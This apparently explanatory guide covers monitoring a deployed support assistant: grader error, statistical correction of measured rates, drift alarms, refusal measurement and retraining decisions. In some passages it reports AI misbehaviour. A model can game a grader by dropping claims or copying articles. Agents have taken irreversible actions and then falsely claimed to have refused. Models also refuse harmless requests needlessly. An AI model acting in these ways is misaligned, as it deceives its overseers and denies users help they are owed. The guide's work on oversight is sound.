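Without such a check, a model can raise its score by saying less. If the assistant drops its second and fourth claims, its score rises from 62.5% to 100%, but the customer no longer learns whether the warranty covers her lid. Copying the whole article would also score 100%. An automated loop can encourage both behaviors if the company trains only on high-scoring answers, especially when the same grader also scores the candidate at the gate. The company can watch for this by tracking the number of claims per answer, the share of wording copied from the articles,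 and how often customers repeat a question.

### Trained graders and general models

Some graders are small models trained specifically to judge whether one text supports another. MiniCheck, for example, has seven billion weights and was trained on about 35,000 examples. A team can also prompt a general-purpose model to do this. The choice affects cost, because checking four claims in each of 100,000 weekly replies takes 400,000 judgments.

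*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with 12 general models on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including news summaries, medical claims and legal texts. It used macro F1, a score that balances missed errors against false flags and gives supported and unsupported statements equal weight. On the original labels, MiniCheck scored 73.4 out of 100 and came second among the nine models ranked. But 6.7% of the labels were wrong and another 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. With the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, MiniCheck scored 81.2 but fell to fifth, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 86.0. MiniCheck did worst on statements that required combining several facts.

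The correction may have favored general models, because Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four general models disagreed with the original label. They left those four out of the ranking, but other general models may judge similarly. People also found the disputed cases hard, and two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models.

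Niwa and colleagues tested newer models on claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Six models had macro F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.77 when they were given the passage that settled each claim, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among as many as ten pages. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell the least. A grader that does well on short, well-chosen passages may therefore do much worse when it has to check claims against everything the assistant's search returns.

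Context can mislead a grader too. When each model was given the customer-style question and the full answer along with the claim, LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Claude Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on direct answers and 77% accurate on details. Three-quarters of the claims were not direct answers, so an overall average mostly reflects the easier claims.

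### Accuracy against human judgments

*The FACTS Leaderboard* compares graders with human ratings on 320 long answers, 68 of which people judged ungrounded. The following counts are calculated from its reported percentages.

| Grader | Ungrounded answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 of 68 (28%) | 18 of 252 (7%) | 12% |
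| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 23% |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 agreed with people on 79% of answers, the same share as a grader that never flagged anything. With the new prompt, agreement fell to 72%, but GPT-5 caught far more of the ungrounded answers. *Verify with Caution* handles this better by using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts and the share of unsupported texts that a grader gets right. By that measure, GPT-5 improved from 60% to 70%. The last column is more worrying for a monitor, because changing the prompt tripled the flag rate on exactly the same answers.

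Other comparisons suggest that graders can be too lenient. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people and GPT-4o judge 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages. They agreed on 56% of pairs. People found no support in 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. On a different set of topics, people saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to the model, so the appliance company's staff should label answers before seeing the grader's verdict.

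Human labels aren't perfect either. An independent judge who reviewed 537 of the pairs agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with the original human judges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was low in both cases, at 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the human judges.

An automated grader's average score can match the human average even when the two disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 scored a policy assistant's answers for groundedness on a scale from 0 to 2. The human scores averaged 1.63 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40. Errors in opposite directions had largely canceled out, and they may not after the assistant or the grader changes.

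A grader may also favor its own answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), models generally rated their own answers higher than other models' answers, by 3.23% on average. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), however, two other graders ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first for avoiding unsupported statements, while Gemini ranked itself second. Combining three graders usually improved accuracy in that study, but the best single grader sometimes did better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models and found that none was best at judging both whether a source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

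### How errors distort the measured rate

Suppose the company's grader flags 80% of unsupported answers and 5% of supported ones. If s is the first rate, f is the second and the true share of unsupported answers is θ, the grader will flag

reading = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

When 4% of answers are unsupported, the grader's reading is 0.80 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.0%. It flags 8,000 of the week's 100,000 answers, and 4,800 of those are supported. If the true rate rises by half, to 6%, the reading rises by less than a fifth, to 4.8% + 4.7% = 9.5%.

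Now suppose the assistant stays the same, but the supplier updates the grader and its false-flag rate rises from 5% to 7%. The reading becomes 3.2% + 6.7% = 9.9%. This small change in the grader moves the chart more than the real decline did.

If the company knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (reading − f) / (s − f).

For a reading of 8.0%, this gives (8.0 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 4%, which is the true rate. The company can estimate s and f by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and finds that it can give a more precise estimate than having people label the same number of test answers, but only for some combinations of error rates.

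The correction fails if the error rates have changed since the company measured them. With the updated grader, a reading of 9.9% gives (9.9 − 5) / 75, or about 6.5%, although the true rate is still 4%. If the false-flag rate fell to 1%, the reading would be about 4.2% and the formula would give a negative rate. Such an impossible result can warn the company that the error rates have changed.

A small calibration set makes the corrected rate imprecise even when the grader is stable. If the company estimates f from 200 supported answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which adds about two points of uncertainty to the corrected rate. That is too much when the true rate is 4%. A weak grader increases the uncertainty because the formula divides by s − f. For GPT-5 with the old prompt, this difference was only 21 points, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured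 rate by almost five.

The grader's error rates can also change because the assistant's answers change. Suppose a new version of the assistant adds unsupported claims so plausible that the grader flags them only as often as supported ones. If these raise the true rate from 4% to 6%, the reading stays at 8.0%, with 3.2% from the old kind of error, 0.1% from the new kind and 4.7% from supported answers.

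### Correcting many scores with a few human labels

A safer approach is to measure the grader's error afresh each week. Prediction-powered inference does this with a small random sample of current answers that both people and the grader judge. Its estimate is

flag rate on all answers − (flag rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

In the week when the false-flag rate rises to 7%, the grader flags 9.9% of all answers. Staff label a random sample of 500 answers and find 20 (4.0%) unsupported. The grader flagged 50 (10.0%) of the same 500, so it overstates the rate by six percentage points. Subtracting this from 9.9% gives a corrected estimate of 3.9%, close to the true 4%. Staff can make this correction without knowing that the grader has changed.

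The staff's own labels already gave an estimate of 4.0%, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise, which it doesn't always do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. By this formula, the standard error is 1.05 percentage points even with the original grader, which flags only 5% of supported answers, compared with 0.88 for the 500 human labels alone. The error is larger because the grader's many false flags add more noise than its extra 99,500 verdicts remove.

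The solution is to rely on the grader only as far as it agrees with people. The estimate then becomes

human rate on the sample + w × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate on the sample).

A weight w of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. The best weight is close to the covariance between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts, which is about 0.39 for the original grader. The table shows the standard error for 500 human labels when 4% of answers are unsupported.

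| Unsupported answers flagged | Supported answers flagged | Human labels only | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.88 points | 1.05 points | 0.74 points |
| 80% | 7% | 0.88 points | 1.20 points | 0.77 points |
| 90% | 1% | 0.88 points | 0.53 points | 0.48 points |

With the best weight, the original grader makes 500 labels as informative as about 700, and the more accurate grader in the last row makes them as informative as more than 1,600. The company might therefore gain more from improving its grader than from hiring another reviewer.

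The sample that staff label has to be random, because if they label only answers that the grader flagged, they will never see the ones it missed. Staff can label whether an answer is correct even if the grader scores groundedness. The estimate will then be of correctness, although the grader's scores may improve it less.

Similar corrections work for other measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings, where people label individual documents but the score is calculated for the whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and a production A/B test.

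### An alarm for rising error

If engineers raise an alarm whenever a weekly estimate crosses a limit, chance will eventually cause a false alarm at any fixed limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered estimates with statistical bounds that allow for continuous checking.

Their monitor first uses data from a period of normal operation to calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate. It then calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and updates this bound at every step. It raises an alarm when

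lower bound on average error > upper bound on normal error + tolerance.

The lower bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds at every step at once with a chosen probability. The monitor can therefore limit the chance that it ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. The guarantee requires random labeled samples, but it holds regardless of how the traffic changes or how accurate the grader is, although a bad grader delays the alarm. In most of the experiments, the limit on the chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is fairly loose but covers the monitor's whole run.

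The design builds on a monitor from a 2021 preprint by Podkopaev and Ramdas. That monitor makes the same comparison and gives the same kind of guarantee, but uses only labeled data. Zhang and colleagues tested both monitors with one labeled example per step, and gave their own 15 unlabeled examples as well. A second model supplied an answer for each unlabeled example, and the monitor adjusted the weight of these answers according to how well the second model had done on recent labeled examples.

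In the language-model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from public benchmarks on medicine, common sense and other subjects. From step 200 on, the researchers added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and the label-only monitor at about step 530. The appliance company, which labels about 71 answers a day, would gain less than half a day from those 30 steps. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450, so a better grader would save the company roughly a day compared with the label-only monitor.

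In a second test, the researchers gradually added noise to images. Error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised one. These results favor mixing human and automated labels, though the improvement over human labels alone is modest. The tests also had exact answers, and the simulated decline in the language model was severe. A rise in a support assistant's error rate from 4% to 6% would be much harder to detect.

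The strong guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive. For the label-only monitor, Zhang and colleagues give a simple upper bound on normal error that adds √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) to the measured rate and has a 5% chance of being too low. With n = 1,000 labeled answers, this adds 3.9 percentage points. If the measured error is 4% and the tolerance is one point, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound exceeds 8.9%. The new monitor uses a tighter method to calculate the upper bound.

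Averaging error from the start of monitoring causes another delay. Suppose error stays at 4% for 50 weeks and then doubles to 8%. The average will take another 17 weeks to pass 5%, even if the company labels every answer. If error had doubled after only four weeks, the average would have passed 5% in the second week after the change. The company could restart the monitor with every release, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm and leave less time to collect evidence.

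### Detecting changes in the grader

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name at the retailer Target. The monitor uses OpenAI's o3 model to score product recommendations, search results and offers from 1 to 10, and it also checks this grader for drift. The scores measure relevance, not groundedness, but either kind of grader can drift because the supplier may change the model without notice. MOSS has found two confirmed faults in Target's systems. In one, the software had filled gaps in the recommendations for a children's board book with items including an adult horror novel.

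On a test of 498 recommendations, o3 agreed with two human reviewers about 84% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other (85%). But small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Nesen and colleagues rewrote it to make o3's output easier for software to read and to reduce the number of alerts, the chance that o3 scored a bad recommendation below a good one fell from 87% to 83%. The same change lowered GPT-5's chance from 84% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

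MOSS runs every four hours and records the average score and the share of low scores for each type of recommendation. It then makes two comparisons:

- To catch sudden changes, it compares the current run with the previous seven days. It issues a warning if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the share of low scores rises by 15 percentage points. It also reports a sudden two-point rise in the average, which is more likely to come from a data fault than from a real improvement.
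- To catch gradual changes, it compares the last seven days with the last 30. It issues a warning if the average has fallen by one point or the share of low scores has risen by ten percentage points.

These limits are wide. The change in the appliance company's grader moved the flag rate by only 1.9 points, too little to trigger either check. The gradual check can also miss a steady decline, because the two averages are centered only about 11.5 days apart. The share of low scores would have to rise by almost 0.9 points a day, or about 26 points a month, to trigger a warning. Nesen and colleagues chose the limits by judgment and have not yet tested how quickly the checks detect a change or how often they raise false alarms.

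The score history alone also doesn't show whether the grader or the recommendations changed. Nesen and colleagues therefore have the grader periodically rescore a fixed calibration set. Since the items never change, a lasting change in their scores suggests that the grader has changed.

The appliance company could keep 1,000 answers that staff have judged to be supported, together with the articles the assistant used. The grader might normally flag 50 of these answers but now flag 70, having added 30 flags and dropped 10. If added and dropped flags were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided toward added flags would occur about once in 900 tries. The set should also include several hundred unsupported answers, because a grader can start to miss more of them while its false-flag rate stays the same.

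If the live flag rate rises while results on the fixed set stay the same, engineers should look at the assistant, the search and the questions customers are asking. If the flag rate rises on both, the grader has probably changed, although the assistant may have as well. A flat live rate can be misleading when results on the fixed set have changed, because the effects of a stricter grader and a better assistant can cancel each other out.

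A fixed set is a weak test of how the grader handles answers unlike those in it. If the set predates the coffee machine, the grader could pass every check and still misjudge half the answers about descaling. The company needs to add new examples over time, keeping the old ones separate so that scores remain comparable. It also needs to keep labeling a random sample of current answers. When it replaces the grader on purpose, it should run the old and new graders on the same week of traffic. Otherwise, a difference between the graders may look like a sudden change in the assistant.

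## Why a steady refusal rate can hide a change in safety

An assistant that declines to answer makes no claims for a groundedness grader to check, so the appliance company tracks refusals separately. The assistant should refuse a customer who asks how to fake a fault to get a new kettle under warranty, but it should help one who asks how to kill the mold in her coffee machine. Because the refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together, it can stay level while the assistant answers more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones.

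### How software counts refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to identify refusals. Software can search answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a classifier trained on labeled answers can sort them, or a grader can read each one.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared phrase matching, a classifier from the SORRY-Bench safety test, and GPT-4o with human labels on 200 answers. Phrase matching found only 53 of the 94 refusals, mostly because models had declined indirectly, but it wrongly counted only 4 of the other 106 answers as refusals. The classifier found 87 refusals and wrongly counted 13 other answers. GPT-4o labeled 94% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for the classifier and 77.5% for phrase matching.

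Answers wrongly counted as refusals distort the measured refusal rate more in live traffic, where refusals are rare. If 2.9% of the appliance company's answers are refusals and the SORRY-Bench classifier makes errors at the same rates as in the study, it will label 14.6% of the answers as refusals. It probably makes fewer errors on answers about kettles, but the company has to measure the error rates on its own traffic before it can correct for them.

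Phrase matching does better on some tests, including a comparison cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) in which it came close to human judgment. But its accuracy can change with each new model, which is a problem for monitoring. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. A phrase list built around "I'm sorry" would record this change of style as a fall in refusals. Punctuation can also prevent a match. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 writes curly apostrophes, which a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe doesn't match. This affected 134 of o3's answers.

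Switching from phrase matching to a classifier doesn't remove this weakness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that the safety classifier Llama Guard usually counted fewer needless refusals than phrase matching did on fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma model, but more on the base model (3.2% compared with 0.4%). The choice of counting method can therefore change how much fine-tuning seems to affect needless refusals. Models used as graders also sometimes refuse to grade. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on whether a model had complied in 95 of 100 cases, but it declined to classify 0.5% of the full set.

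### Answers that are hard to classify

The definition of a refusal can affect the measured refusal rate more than counting errors do. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* put the same moral dilemma to GPT-4o 1,000 times. The refusal rate was 13.7% when only short, flat refusals counted, and 43.6% when every answer with refusal language counted. The difference came from 299 answers that opened by declining but then discussed the dilemma.

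Li and colleagues classify an answer by whether it provides what was requested, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then comply. Partial answers still need a rule, which may depend on whether the request is harmful. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) counts a partial refusal of a harmless request as a needless refusal. For harmful requests, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable details.

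An assistant may also redirect the customer. If asked how to run a blender with its safety lock disabled, it might explain how to book a repair. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals offered a safer alternative. The company should record these answers separately, because a model that moves from flat refusals to redirection may use fewer of the usual refusal phrases without becoming less safe.

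A model that answers "I don't know" is usually missing information. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates cases where a model can't help from those where it shouldn't, but lists of refusal phrases can fail to distinguish them. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", so it would match "I don't know when your parcel will arrive". If such answers suddenly become more common, engineers should check the search index before suspecting the model's safety training.

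Some systems have a separate filter that blocks requests before the model answers. Li and colleagues left out the 2% of requests that a filter had blocked. That makes sense when comparing models, but a customer gets no help whether the filter blocks the request or the model refuses it. The company should log filter blocks and model refusals separately and watch both. If it loosens the filter, more harmful requests will reach the model, and the model's refusal rate will rise even though its weights haven't changed.

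An agent, a model that can act through software tools, may stop midway through a task. For example, if a customer demands refunds for two orders he never placed, the agent might pay the first and refuse the second. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) counts a whole run as refused if any message is a refusal, so this run would count as refused. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports agents that took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. *TAMAS* (2025) has separate codes for agents that refuse at once, start and then refuse, or try and fail. The company would need the log of tool calls to distinguish these cases.

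### One rate from two kinds of request

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. The overall refusal rate is then

h × (refusal rate on harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (refusal rate on harmless requests).

Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, and the assistant refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.9%.

After retraining, the assistant refuses 60% of harmful requests and 1.7% of harmless ones:

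0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1.7% = 2.9%.

The table shows both cases for 100,000 requests a week, along with a third case in which the original model stays in service and the share of harmful requests doubles.

| | Harmful share | Overall refusal rate | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 2.9% | 100 | 980 |
| Retrained model | 2% | 2.9% | 800 | 1,666 |
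| Original model, more harmful requests | 4% | 4.8% | 200 | 960 |

Retraining raised compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 40% and made needless refusals more common. But total refusals fell only from 2,880 to 2,866, and a weekly total this size typically varies by about 50 by chance. In the third case, a monitor would raise an alarm although the model's behavior is unchanged. Retraining the model would be the wrong response, though the company may still want to know why more people are sending harmful requests.

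### Separating the model from the traffic

To check whether the model has changed, the company can add harmful and harmless requests to the fixed questions it gives every version, and report a refusal rate for each group.

The public test XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) reports refusals on the two parts separately. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds longer conversations, such as a language lesson in which the model follows several instructions and then refuses a harmless one.

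Given 200 harmful requests, the original model in the example would answer about 10 and the retrained one about 80, a difference that is easy to detect. The rise in needless refusals from 1% to 1.7% is much harder to detect. The company would need a separate sample of about 3,400 ordinary requests for each version to detect it with 80% power. Harmless prompts that look dangerous make a more sensitive test if models refuse them more often, but the refusal rate on those prompts can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

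The company should run both versions on the same day, because results can change from one day to another. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* reports that the share of GPT-4o's answers that refused or avoided a choice rose from about 49% to 69% in nine days, on the same prompt and under the same version name.

A fixed set can't reveal new kinds of misuse, so the company also has to label live requests. A weekly random sample of 500 contains about ten harmful requests, which would usually be enough to reveal a fall in their refusal rate from 95% to 60%. A fall to 90% doubles the number of harmful requests answered, but detecting it with 80% power takes about 150 harmful requests, or 15 weeks of labeling.

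Staff can find harmful requests faster if software first sorts the requests by apparent risk. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The flagged group then contains 6,700 requests a week, of which 1,800 are harmful. If staff label 250 of these each week, about 67 will be harmful, and the company will have its 150 harmful requests in a little over two weeks. To estimate rates for all traffic, the company has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their true shares of traffic.

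The other 250 labels go to the remaining 93,300 requests, which include 200 harmful ones that the classifier missed. Staff will see one of these 200 only about every other week. They are especially concerning because wording that gets a harmful request past the classifier may also get it past the assistant.

Sorting requests by intent is hard even for capable models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and agreed with its labels on 78 of 100. Such errors can mislead a company that charts refusals in the flagged group without labeling the requests. In the example, the refusal rate in that group falls from 26% to 17% after retraining. As with the groundedness grader, an update to the classifier could also change this rate even if the assistant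 stayed the same. Staff who label requests should do so before they see the replies, since a refusal can make an ordinary question look suspicious.

The mix of harmful requests can change too. The 16 models that Li and colleagues tested did not comply with 95% of prompts about violent crime, but the figure was only 47% for prompts seeking specialized advice. If harmful traffic shifted from an even split between the two to one quarter violent crime and three quarters advice, the combined rate would drop from 71% to 59% without any change in the models. Tracking separate rates for a few kinds of harm would prevent this confusion.

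### How ordinary fine-tuning changes refusals

The retrained model in the example is invented, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that received GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama-2 model. Safety declined unevenly, and fraud and malware were among the weaker categories. The fine-tuned models still did well on harmless tasks, so they could have passed a gate that tested only accuracy.

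Later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge. After training on school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of prompts, up from 5.1%, but the rate for Qwen-3-4B fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same math problems. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three medically fine-tuned models were less safe than their originals and one was safer.

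Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could produce surprisingly different safety results. The choice of test also affects the result. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the math-trained Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

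Their results also show that a model can refuse less without doing more harm. Models complied with harmful prompts more often than they gave harmful answers, so some answers were safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, the compliance rate and the harmful rate often moved in opposite directions. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on multiple-choice questions, it answered many harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so the model's reported harmful rate of 48.7% is inflated. A company that fine-tunes for a narrow output format should read some of the answers before it trusts such a figure.

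An automated loop may weaken refusals through its choice of training examples. Suppose 10% of ordinary answers get a thumbs-up, but only 1% of refusals do. If the company trains only on answers with a thumbs-up, refusals that make up 2.9% of its traffic will make up only 0.3% of its training examples.

The company can add examples of correct refusals, but this may not fully restore safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, the rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still above the original 5.5%.

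Adding refusals to the training data can also make a model turn away harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led models to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked toxic. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its training data included 256 short refusals, but only 16% when it included 2,048. Its compliance with one set of harmful prompts fell only from 3% to 1%. With 1,024 examples that explained what was wrong with a request but left out the stock refusal, the model answered 71% of the harmless prompts, compared with 24% for the same number of short refusals, and still complied with only 3% of the harmful ones.

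## Responding to an alarm: retraining, rollback and renewing the tests

The appliance company's staff normally find about 25 wrong answers in their weekly random sample of 500. One Monday they find 40, a failure rate of 8% instead of the usual 5%. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 200 weeks, so the monitor raises an alarm. The company can hold (keep the incumbent in service and suspend retraining while staff investigate), roll back to an earlier version, repair something outside the model, or retrain. The right choice depends on the cause, which staff can't determine from the alarm alone.

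### Finding out what changed

Staff should check the monitor before changing the model. A new reviewer may be grading more strictly, or a change to the sampling software may have sent reviewers more of the difficult questions. Staff can detect stricter grading by regrading some old answers, and a sampling error by comparing the sample's mix of topics with that of all traffic.

If the failures are real, engineers can run the incumbent and a version from before the trouble began on the same recent requests. They should also run both on older requests from the reference window. All the requests go through the live system, and staff grade the answers by current rules. The table gives idealized failure rates.

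| What changed | Incumbent, old requests | Incumbent, recent requests | Earlier version, old requests | Earlier version, recent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 8% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| The traffic | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| The surrounding system or the correct answers | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Engineers can distinguish the two possibilities in the last row by comparing today's answers with the ones customers originally received. If the answers differ, something in the system has probably changed. If they are the same but now count as wrong, the correct answer has changed.

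If the two versions disagree on 6% of requests, about 400 requests are enough to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. Comparing the two periods takes about 830 requests from each, because each period contains different requests. Real results will be harder to interpret if two things changed in the same week.

### One alarm with four possible causes

Suppose the company has just started selling its coffee machine, which accounts for 5% of questions. If everything else still fails 5% of the time, the assistant must be getting 65% of the coffee-machine questions wrong. Both versions will fail on these questions. Retraining can help, but most of the answers about the machine in last week's logs are wrong, and some customers will have given those a thumbs-up. Staff should first write a help article and a set of correct answers. The article alone may solve most of the problem.

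The same alarm could come from an outdated article. Suppose 3% of conversations concern the refund period, and all of those answers became wrong when the company shortened it from 30 days to 14. Automatic retraining would reinforce the error. Each week's logs contain 3,000 conversations with the old answer, and if customers give 10% of them a thumbs-up, 300 will enter the training data as good examples. The company should instead correct the article, the held-out set and the training archive. Until then, it can hold back replies that state a refund period and send those customers to staff. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described a customer-support chatbot with a similar filter that removed replies in which it detected a time.

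A serving fault could also explain the rise. If 6% of requests go to misconfigured servers where 55% of answers fail, and 5% fail elsewhere, the overall failure rate is 8%. Both versions of the model will do badly on the misconfigured servers and normally on the others. A retrained model would run on the same servers, and it might learn from their garbled answers. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, call adapting to corrupted inputs "an error rather than a repair", because the relationship the model should learn hasn't changed.

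Finally, customers may have manipulated the feedback. Suppose a group that wants refunds after the deadline gives a thumbs-up to 500 answers that promise an exception, one per conversation. Other customers give only 100 thumbs-ups to answers about late refunds. The group produces 0.5% of the week's traffic but 83% of the positively rated examples about late refunds. The incumbent was trained on these examples and now promises exceptions to anyone who asks about refunds. Rolling back makes sense because the earlier version does not do this, but if the retraining loop keeps running, the next candidate will learn to make the same promise. The company has to block retraining until it has removed the group's ratings, and it could then limit how many ratings it counts from each customer.

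An automated retraining loop needs a check on its training data as well as on the finished model. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a bug in the code that samples today's data to train tomorrow's model. Comparing the sample with the traffic would reveal the bug. But blocking retraining whenever something is wrong may be impractical. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Parameswaran, 2023) reports that new batches of data in such pipelines almost always contain some corrupted features, and that it is hard to tell when a batch is bad enough to block. The system it describes at Meta summarizes the quality of each dated batch and compares the summaries. In a case study with Instagram data, the system's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged 2.1 times that of a baseline method.

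### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

Unnecessary retraining costs computing time and may introduce a regression, while a delay after a real change lets errors accumulate. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when

probability of a real shift > cost of retraining / cost of not retraining after a shift.

If a training run costs $2,000 and leaving a real shift uncorrected would cost $10,000, the company should retrain when it thinks a shift is at least 20% likely. It can assume a higher probability around known events such as product launches.

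This rule assumes that retraining would remove most of the loss. If that is true in only one of four equally likely cases, the expected saving falls to $2,500 and the threshold rises to 80%. Finding the cause of an alarm can therefore be worth more than a better estimate of whether something has changed. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also compares the total cost of retraining with that of keeping the old model, and bases its decision on a forecast of future performance.

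Alarms can be a poor guide to timing even when retraining would help. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining of a simple linear classifier with two alarm-based policies, each limited to between five and 20 training runs. When the model stayed fixed between runs, scheduled retraining beat the alarm-based policies on synthetic data by 8.6 percentage points after sudden changes and 9.8 to 16.0 points after gradual ones. One alarm responded to a high error rate and used up most of its runs on noise before the change came. The other, a statistical drift detector, missed gradual changes. The alarm-based policies did better than scheduled retraining only when old and new patterns alternated.

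Dasari also had to reject a fraud dataset as a test of retraining. In it, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, but the model's performance did not fall consistently. When he tuned the drift detector on this dataset, false alarms used up the entire retraining budget in 51 of 54 configurations.

The old model also keeps serving customers while the new one trains. If training takes the appliance company a day and a canary release takes a week, the old model will handle about 114,000 more conversations. At a failure rate of 8%, it will give wrong answers in about 9,100 of them. A rollback or a corrected article could take effect the same day.

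Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious system that can retrain, alert a person or roll back. It retrains only if a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount (five percentage points by default). If the detector has found a change but either of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts a person. A new model first gets 20% of traffic and then all of it. The system rolls back if the new model does worse than its predecessor or the inputs look corrupted.

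The tests, on 13 streams of tabular data such as electricity and airline records, don't show that this caution generally helps. When a training run cost as much as one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the best average result on every stream, though sometimes tied with other policies. On four streams, the cautious system beat both of these policies, as well as never retraining, over a range of higher training costs. If a wrong answer costs the appliance company $5, its $2,000 training run costs as much as 400 wrong answers, which is within that range for all four streams. On the other nine, the system didn't clearly beat all three policies over any range of costs.

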